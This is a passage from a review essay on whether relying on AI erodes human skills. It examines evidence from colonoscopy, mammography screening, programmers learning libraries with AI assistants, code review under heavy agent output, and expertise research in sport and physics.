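If the fall were real and lasted, the figure from Zhang and colleagues would imply about a fifth more cancers after colonoscopy. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy versus 0.062). Any loss may therefore have mostly affected growths less likely to do harm.

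Lack of practice is unlikely to have eroded a skill built up over decades, because the doctors had used the software for only about three months and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to such help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI. If this is right, the Polish doctors kept their skill but picked up a bad habit, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

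A change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. On January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

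The colonoscopies done with the software on are a reason to take this possibility seriously. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also less than the 28.4% before they had any software, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software raised the detection rate by three points, the results would look the same whether the rate had first fallen by six points because the new patients had fewer adenomas or because the doctors had become worse at finding them.

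In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Chance may also have contributed, since the two centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had just had an unusually good few months. Still, the rate fell at all four centers, and only four of the doctors improved.

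The result also matters for judging the software. In 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of this gain may come from doctors doing worse than usual when the software was off. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

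### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the same worry in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of five millimeters or more.

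| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided colonoscopies before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| When the doctors worked unaided again | On days without AI, while they used it on other days | After the AI phase had ended |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Average number of colonoscopies with AI per doctor | About 39 | About 134 |
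| Detection before and after, experienced doctors | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Detection before and after, inexperienced doctors | None took part | 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | None took part | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed by more than chance could explain. The rise among the inexperienced doctors almost disappears after adjusting for who did each colonoscopy, because the doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did very few of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Unlike the Polish odds ratio, the Norwegian ones aren't adjusted for differences between patients.

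For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. For the inexperienced doctors, it is 0.79, which would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. The Norwegian data therefore make a lasting loss of more than about five percentage points unlikely in either group, but they don't rule out a loss of three.

The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than they seem. An odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 falls within the range for experienced doctors in both countries. In Norway, that would mean a loss of two to five percentage points.

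Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had picked up a habit, and it would be easy to miss in the Norwegian data. The experienced Norwegian doctors did about 174 colonoscopies each, on average, in the last phase. If they had done worse in the first 20 and then recovered, their average result for the phase would hardly show it.

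They also argue that the Polish doctors had the stronger exposure to AI, but this is doubtful. The Norwegian doctors averaged more than three times as many colonoscopies with AI as Budzyń and colleagues counted for the Polish doctors. Three very busy doctors raise the Norwegian average, but even the other ten did about 95 each.

How much the doctors relied on the software may matter more. In Norway, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it (26.7% with, 28.3% without), and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The Norwegian measure could also hide a loss of skill, because it ignores polyps smaller than five millimeters. If the Polish doctors mostly missed small adenomas, the Norwegian doctors could have missed them too without affecting their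 results.

While the inexperienced doctors had the AI, their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. The researchers had expected some of the gain to last, but it didn't, so the software helped these doctors find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own. Some loss of skill may even be hidden, since by the last phase they had on average 17 more months of experience than in the first, which might have been expected to make them better. But three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase, so the results for this group are less certain than the total suggests.

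A third study followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their unaided detection rates. A letter about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal." Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

Randomized crossover trials, which Budzyń and colleagues call for, would give a clearer answer. Half the doctors would start with AI and half without, then swap after some months. A change in the patients, like the one in Poland, would affect both groups equally. Such a trial should also measure how many polyps the doctors find when the software is on but fails to mark them. Both the Polish and the Norwegian study tested unaided performance, which is only an indirect measure of the ability to catch the software's mistakes.

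### Radiologists who read few scans

No published study seems to have measured how well radiologists read scans unaided after long-term AI use, so nobody knows whether they have lost skill. In July and August 2026, Sánchez (2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) searched for studies of doctors' unaided performance after using AI, in any specialty, and cites only the Polish study. The search wasn't exhaustive, since it missed the Norwegian trial.

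Evidence that radiologists do better with AI can't fill this gap. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which trainee radiologists made fewer errors scoring chest X-rays when they used an AI tool, and they take this as a sign that AI can improve trainees' skills. But the trainees were using the tool when they made fewer errors, and the inexperienced doctors in Norway also did better with AI but didn't keep the gain. Oettl and colleagues accept that using AI too early could lead to never-skilling, which they consider a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

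The nearest substitute is evidence on radiologists who read few scans. Regulators assume that practice matters. American rules require doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 every two years, while Britain's screening program has long expected 5,000 a year. This tenfold difference suggests that nobody has established how much practice is enough.

Buist and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, found that radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms but caught a similar share of the cancers. If the same pattern holds when a radiologist starts reading fewer, they would probably still recognize most cancers but call back more healthy women. That loss would be milder than pessimists fear. However, the study compared different radiologists, and few of those who read little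 had once read much more. Those who read a lot may also have chosen the work because they are good at it.

The minimums also don't measure practice at searching scans unaided, which is the kind that matters here. A radiologist can meet either one while reading every scan with AI marks on it.

### When software takes over part of the reading

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared double reading with AI-supported reading, about 90% of the scans in the AI group had only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). For 1,000 women, this means about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

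Sánchez reports that, among almost 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and that AI reduced their workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had overlooked, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group.

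This trial is much better evidence about the balance of benefit and harm than the experiments with deliberately wrong advice. The radiologists presumably had some automation bias, but the software helped them more than the bias hurt them. Programs elsewhere report similar gains. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and cut the workload by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with AI in Britain and found 17.7% more cancers with 32% less reading time.

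None of this shows that the radiologists kept their skill. They had learned to read mammograms before the software arrived, so Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies here too. The new arrangement also depends more on each radiologist. When the AI misses a cancer, it may also rate the scan as low risk, so only one radiologist reads it. If that radiologist relies on the absence of marks, as the readers tested by Taib and colleagues may have done, there is no second reader to catch the mistake.

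Some programs may go further and let software clear scans that no person sees. Radiologists would then read fewer scans, but a larger share of those would show cancer. If software cleared half of the scans, that share would rise from 0.4% to about 0.8%, Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). That might help a little, since people are more likely to miss a cancer when cancers are rare.

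How much practice each radiologist loses depends on how a screening program uses the time AI saves. Suppose its radiologists each read 6,000 scans a year, and AI cuts the total workload by 44%. If the program keeps them all on the same work, each will read about 3,400, which is seven times the American minimum but well below the British one. If it keeps only as many as it needs, each will still read 6,000. But if the software then failed for a month, the program would have just over half the radiologists it needed.

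## What coding assistants and agents do to programmers' skills

Programmers have to keep learning new tools throughout their careers. They may have to learn a new language or library (a package of ready-made code) several times a year, whereas radiologists look for much the same signs of cancer as they did ten years ago. Even veteran programmers therefore risk never learning a skill (never-skilling) as well as losing one they have (deskilling). The best experiments so far test for never-skilling.

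### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as serving other customers while waiting for a payment company to respond. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

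Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested their understanding of the ideas behind Trio and their ability to read code and find errors in it, all of which a reviewer needs. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could.

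Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 participants without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone who had it completed both.

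The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors, and narrowest on the questions about reading code. That is bad for oversight, because an engineer who can follow an agent's code but can't see why it fails would approve the double refund. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the test had 14 questions, so there were only a few of each type.

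Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The experiment is therefore evidence of never-skilling, the failure to acquire a new skill, among people who already know how to program. It provides no evidence on whether they lost skills they already had.

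The researchers had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early trial, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next trial, even after explicit warnings. For the main study, the researchers changed recruitment platforms and watched screen recordings.

### What fixing an error may teach

Shen and Tamkin suspect that the participants without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The median was three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some errors were typing mistakes that teach nothing about Trio, but others came from misunderstanding how it works.

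In this style of programming, calling a function may only prepare work, which the program carries out when the code also contains an instruction to wait for it. A programmer who forgets that instruction gets a warning that the work never ran. To fix this, the programmer has to find out why, and so learns how the library schedules its work. The quiz tested this kind of knowledge. Participants with the assistant saw far fewer of these warnings because most had code that worked the first time they ran it.

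This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers decided at random who got the assistant, not who ran into errors. A direct test might give everyone the same AI-written code, but add faults for half of them to repair, and then compare what the two groups learn.

The screen recordings show how 24 of the participants used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
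|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

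The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, which is as good as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33% and account for the AI group's whole deficit. The four people who used the assistant most thoroughly for checking had the lowest scores and the longest times. They sent it many requests but left it to solve the problems, much as a busy engineer may keep sending code back to an agent until the error message goes away.

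Errors can't be the only way to learn, since the two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions did best. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing more code by hand didn't help when the AI had written it.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show which habits help or harm learning. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tools they have. The 86% figure also comes from only two people.

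The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so both groups might have remembered equally little a month later. Nobody needed Trio for their job either, and someone who did would have had more reason to understand it. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and it only answered in a chat window. An agent leaves people even less to do, so Shen and Tamkin expect it to reduce learning further.

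Not knowing Trio would do little harm if nobody ever had to check the AI's Trio code. The participants who handed the tasks to the AI got working programs, and their lack of knowledge would have caused problems only if the code had contained a fault that the tests missed.

### Giving up sooner

A programmer who has to take over from an agent needs persistence as well as knowledge. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had a chatbot with access to the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

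| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 participants without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everybody before the chatbot became available. The gap was six points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

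Even if everyone who skipped an extra problem would have solved it, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. In the fractions experiment, the people without AI had had more practice. That explanation is less convincing for the reading experiment, because few adults become better readers by answering five questions. There it seems more likely that people who had just had help made less effort, as Budzyń and colleagues also suspected of the Polish endoscopists.

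If lack of effort explains the result, the stakes should matter. Unlike an engineer responsible for a release, these participants had nothing to lose by skipping a problem. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they don't know whether the effect would last an hour or grow with months of use.

In the second experiment, participants also reported how they used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern. But the 37 people who had the chatbot and said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Since a chatbot they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, they were probably better or more determined to begin with, even though the earlier test found no significant difference.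 The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to control how much people relied on AI by deducting points for using it. In their experiment, 124 people solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle part of the session, two of the three groups could get AI hints, each showing where one object belonged. One group lost 0.1 points per hint and the other lost 0.18.

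All three groups got faster with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where hints were expensive and by 1.32 where they were cheap. Pessimists would expect this pattern, but the differences could be due to chance. In the final round, when nobody had hints, the three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed, with people who had had cheap hints taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had hints and 87 for those who had had expensive ones.

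When Wu and colleagues compared individuals, they found that how long people thought before asking for a hint predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. In their model, one more minute of independent work, out of 20, goes with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. Here too, people chose how long to think. Still, thinking time is a plausible reason why two people can use AI equally often and learn different amounts.

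### Seven years of practice records

An hour-long experiment can't show how programmers' skills change over a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses records from Codeforces, a website where people practice on programming problems and compete for ratings. The data cover 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025, before and after the release of AI coding tools. Some of these users also reached the finals of two international contests held under supervision and without AI.

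Yao couldn't see who used AI, and instead combined three signs it might leave in practice into a score. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

Among users who had not reached the finals of the supervised contests, those with a higher score gained less in the ratings after the release of ChatGPT. A score one standard deviation higher went with a gain 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached the finals. Among the 67 finalists in the university contest who had started competing since AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had moved further toward the AI pattern were on teams that did slightly better in the final, where they had no AI (p = 0.055).

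Yao interprets this as two ways of using AI that look alike from outside. Some people let it do the practice for them, and others use it to get more out of their own practice. The qualifying rounds also ban AI, which keeps out most of the first group, so the finalists who show the AI pattern are mostly from the second. If that is right, a company can't tell from programmers' output which of them are learning.

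But the evidence for this is thin. Practice habits had started to change before ChatGPT came out, and there was no clear jump when it did. The shift toward first-time solutions was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI was most likely to succeed, so the score may partly measure something other than AI use. Finalists were also more likely than others to stop practicing and drop out of the comparison, and Yao calculates that this alone could explain nearly all the difference between the two groups. The ratings come from unsupervised contests, where some people may also have used AI.

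### Professionals who keep using the tools

Experiments with people at work have had less discouraging results. Yao describes a three-month trial in which AI improved the documents that practicing patent lawyers drafted. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers still did better than colleagues who had never had it, so they seem to have learned something from using it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had relied on it instead of learning. In a call center, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they started using it.

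These results suggest that working with AI need not erode an expert's skill, at least over a few months. But lawyers who draft with an AI model still read and revise every document, while a programmer may give an agent a whole task and look only at the result.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many said their skills had broadened. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases were building user interfaces, and researchers were making their own data visualizations. One engineer said that building something, arranging meetings and revising it used to take several weeks, but could now be done in a working session of a few hours with colleagues there to comment. Optimists hope that such rapid feedback will improve people's judgment.

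Some of this breadth comes from the tool, though. A server engineer who had produced a complex interface told the impressed designers that Claude had made it. The engineer can now deliver interfaces, but may be no better at spotting a bad one. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. They may have had no skill in those tasks to lose, but they may end up responsible for work they have never learned to check.

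Others worried that their understanding would become shallower. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the whole system works in the process. With Claude, they go straight to the problem and don't gain that understanding. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude takes skills that using it may erode, much as Bainbridge warned. One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it.

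Their colleagues disagreed about how serious this was. One engineer admitted losing skills but expected to get them back if needed, which fits the evidence that pilots relearn quickly. Another thought the idea of getting rusty assumed programming would one day go back to how it was. A few sometimes did a task by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it.

Employees gave these opinions, under their own names, to a company that sells the tool. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Since the staff had some reason to praise the product, their worries may deserve more weight than their enthusiasm. But people are also poor judges of their own skill, and the 30 airline pilots Gillen tested overrated theirs.

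Besides asking for opinions, Anthropic analyzed 200,000 records of work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions the agent took without human input in each session rose from an average of about ten to 21. The number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks had become harder. At that time, more than half of the staff said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Agents now do much more, so these employees were getting more hands-on practice than many programmers do today.

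None of these studies followed experienced programmers for a year or more and measured how many faults they could find without AI. Shen and Tamkin tested what people learned in an hour, Yao tracked contest results, and Anthropic asked people how they felt. These studies therefore can't show whether programmers' ability to find faults is declining, holding steady or improving. The colonoscopy studies were possible because hospitals routinely record how many growths each doctor finds. Software companies could do something similar by planting errors in code and recording how many each programmer finds.

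### What happens to review when output doubles

It is easier to measure how much reviewing people do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average developer had gone from 21 proposed changes a month to 44, and the changes had become larger.

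The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

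Percentages hide part of what happened, because the total grew so much. For every 100 changes that the company used to produce, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. If commenting is a sign of careful reading, reviewers were getting as much practice at it as ever, but any particular fault was less likely to come before a careful reader. Some reviewers may have looked closely at changes they approved without comment, since good code needs none.

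So far this has not obviously harmed the company. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature in the same part of the code. This gives some support to the view that machines can take over the checking. But neither measure would detect a fault that nobody had noticed yet, or a system that was gradually becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

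The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped far more than in old ones. Other companies may see a smaller increase in code, and so less pressure on reviewers.

### Reviewers who approve more and more

Lighter review may result from reviewers getting used to agents as well as from heavier workloads. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, although the agents' changes had not become smaller. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so people had not become more lenient in general.

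*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience of agents, while the date made almost no difference. This suggests that the rise wasn't just due to better agents, which should have raised approval over time for new and experienced reviewers alike. The pattern held for 65% of the reviewers.

Even this doesn't show that people were reviewing less well. Experienced users may have learned which tasks an agent can handle and how to describe them, in which case more of its work deserved approval. Or their response threshold may have risen while they remained able to tell good code from bad when they looked. To find out, researchers would have to check how much of the approved code was faulty.

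By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in public software projects, the share of agents' changes merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about the rate for human-written code by early 2026. Early users apparently trusted agents too much and then grew more careful. Both trends could be real, because more changes may get a human review while each review becomes more superficial.

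In the same study, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to look at 40% of the agents' changes, while no one but the author read 22% of human-written changes. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as an author checking their own work.

In a survey of 2,590 developers by Murphy-Hill and three colleagues, 47% of those who answered the question said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. More than half found reviewing more mentally draining than before AI. Forty percent said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. Code authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes, according to 49% of respondents, while 26% said this happened less often.

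About 71% of the developers surveyed said their reviewing had shifted toward larger questions such as design and purpose, and 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. Some interviewees were glad AI now dealt with small mistakes. However, developers who used AI to review had at least as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't, perhaps because the people with the most to review were the first to turn to it. Fewer than one in ten of the developers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer.

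Code review has also been a way to learn. Junior programmers find out from reviewers' comments what was wrong with their code, and reviewers get to know parts of the system that others wrote. In the survey, 62% said that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee described being a mere go-between, whose comments the code's author passed straight to an AI model. Half of respondents said that reviewing had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed.

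Respondents were more evenly split on whether code review had become less useful for keeping up with how the system works, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One developer had built an AI agent to help with reviews but was reluctant to let it run every day unattended, because reviewing was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

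## Can people who rarely do a task still review it?

Programmers who hand their coding to agents may still spend a lot of time reviewing the code. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the typical respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week. Whether people can stay good at reviewing code without writing it depends on how much of the skill of doing a task is needed to check it, which for some tasks is hardly any.

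### When checking is easier than doing

Someone who has never solved a sudoku can check a finished one as reliably as a champion. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking it takes a few minutes, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A proof in Lean is similar, except that a machine does the checking. A test suite is also similar for the behavior it covers, since anybody can see that a test has failed.

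These checks are easy because somebody has written down exactly what counts as success and any failure shows in the finished work. Neither is true of a missing requirement. The refund code went wrong because it lacked a marker, and an engineer can only notice that something is missing by knowing what should be there, which a programmer also needs to know to write the code.

A design that will fail in a year is even harder to catch. Suppose the agent builds the shop's order system so that each order can record only one payment. This meets the request and passes every test. Ten months later the shop starts selling gift cards, customers want to split a purchase between a gift card and a bank card, and the shop has to rewrite every program that handles orders. To object at the start, a reviewer would have had to predict this problem, and the people most likely to predict it have probably dealt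 with the consequences of such a design before.

The easy checks are also the easiest to automate. As companies automate them, missing requirements and doubtful designs will make up more of what people review, so each hour of human review may require more knowledge of the work, even if people spend fewer hours reviewing. One developer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but created another when people viewed their mail in the usual way. The team noticed this only after accepting the change.

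### Players, coaches and sportswriters

Basketball allows a fairly clean comparison between playing and watching, because coaches and journalists may see as much of the game as players do. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed clips of free throws, half of them successful, to ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. They stopped each clip at one of ten points, the earliest less than half a second after it began, and asked whether the ball would go in.

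| | Right | Wrong | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

Overall, the coaches and journalists were barely more accurate than the novices. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the players and 80% for the novices, though the gap between them and the novices could be due to chance. The players were already more accurate before the ball left the shooter's hands, so they must have been reading the shooter's body.

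Later research is less clear. *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* tested 88 men and found that players predicted shots better than non-athletes only once the ball was falling. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes studies in which experts did better only on successful shots, perhaps because they tended to expect success. That tendency can't explain the 2008 result, because players who simply expected success would have been wrong about many of the missed shots.

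Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Kicking in or kicking out?*, compared rugby players who take kicks at goal with teammates who don't. Both groups had seen plenty of kicks. In an online test of predicting whether a kick would succeed, the kickers scored roughly the equivalent of 54% correct, which is little better than chance. Their teammates scored 50%, and people who had never played rugby scored 47%. The kickers clearly beat their teammates only when they saw the kick from behind. From that angle, players who had taken more kicks predicted better, but those who had watched more matches did not.

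These experiments are a poor guide to code review. Players have a fraction of a second to predict a shot and may do it by mentally simulating the movement, which has no obvious counterpart in reading code. By the last clips, when the ball was almost at the basket, hardly anyone got it wrong. An engineer with time to run the code may similarly see what it does without having written anything like it. The most applicable finding is that people can watch something for years without learning to predict how it will turn out. Gymnastics judges are a closer match to code reviewers because they score a finished performance, but studies disagree on whether being able to perform a skill makes them better at judging it.

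### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make perhaps the best case that people can judge work they have never done. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk and think about a practice as its practitioners do, and argue that people can acquire it by talking with practitioners for long enough. Someone who learns a field this way can't do the work, but may be able to make technical judgments about it as well as those who can. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues argue that scientific peer review depends on this ability, since reviewers often assess work outside their own specialty.

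In an "imitation game", a judge compares written answers from a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell who is who. Collins played the pretender himself. He had spent about a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space), but he could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that nine physicists read his answers to seven technical questions alongside a real specialist's. Seven of the physicists couldn't tell which answers were his, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

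By 2015 he had been going to only about one of their meetings a year. He took a new eight-question test, and this time several groups both answered the questions and marked the answers, which came in random order. Marking is a form of review, so the results show how well each group could recognize good work. The maximum score was 32.

| Who marked | Specialists' answers | Collins's answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers |
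|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists new to the subject | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

Collins's marks separated the specialists from the other physicists and the social scientists about as sharply as the specialists' own marks did. The two newcomers gave everyone nearly the same marks. Recognizing good answers therefore took a lot of knowledge but didn't require practice as a physicist. General training in physics didn't help much, since physicists from other specialties scored only two points more than the social scientists. By the same logic, a good programmer may be a poor reviewer of code in an unfamiliar field.

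Collins had become worse at marking, however. One question asked why physicists might build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air, so he thought the physicists had answered incorrectly. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but researchers had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A reviewer whose knowledge is out of date can confidently reject good work.

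He thought a short conversation could fill such gaps, but getting to know the people again would take years. When a promising signal appeared in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people in the first two days. He roughly knew only 20 of them, whereas a few years earlier he might have known 40, so he often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message. Code reviewers can no longer rely on knowing the author either. In a study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, one reviewer said they used to check less rigorously when a colleague's code typically worked, but that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

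These results come from one unusually dedicated person testing his own theory. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise would fade without regular contact with people who do the work, although they say this still needs testing. If they are right, a reviewer who never writes code could maintain this expertise by working alongside programmers who do. But if a company's agents write all the code, its reviewers will have no such colleagues to learn from. They could question the agents instead, as long as they can tell when an agent's explanation is wrong.

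### Coaches who used to play

Unlike Collins, most people who supervise agents today used to do the work by hand. Basketball coaches offer some evidence of whether such experience still helps decades later. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) studied seven seasons of the NBA, the top American basketball league. A team coached by a former all-star ranked perhaps six places higher, out of 29, than one whose coach had never played in the league. Teams that hired a former top player as coach also tended to improve more within a year.

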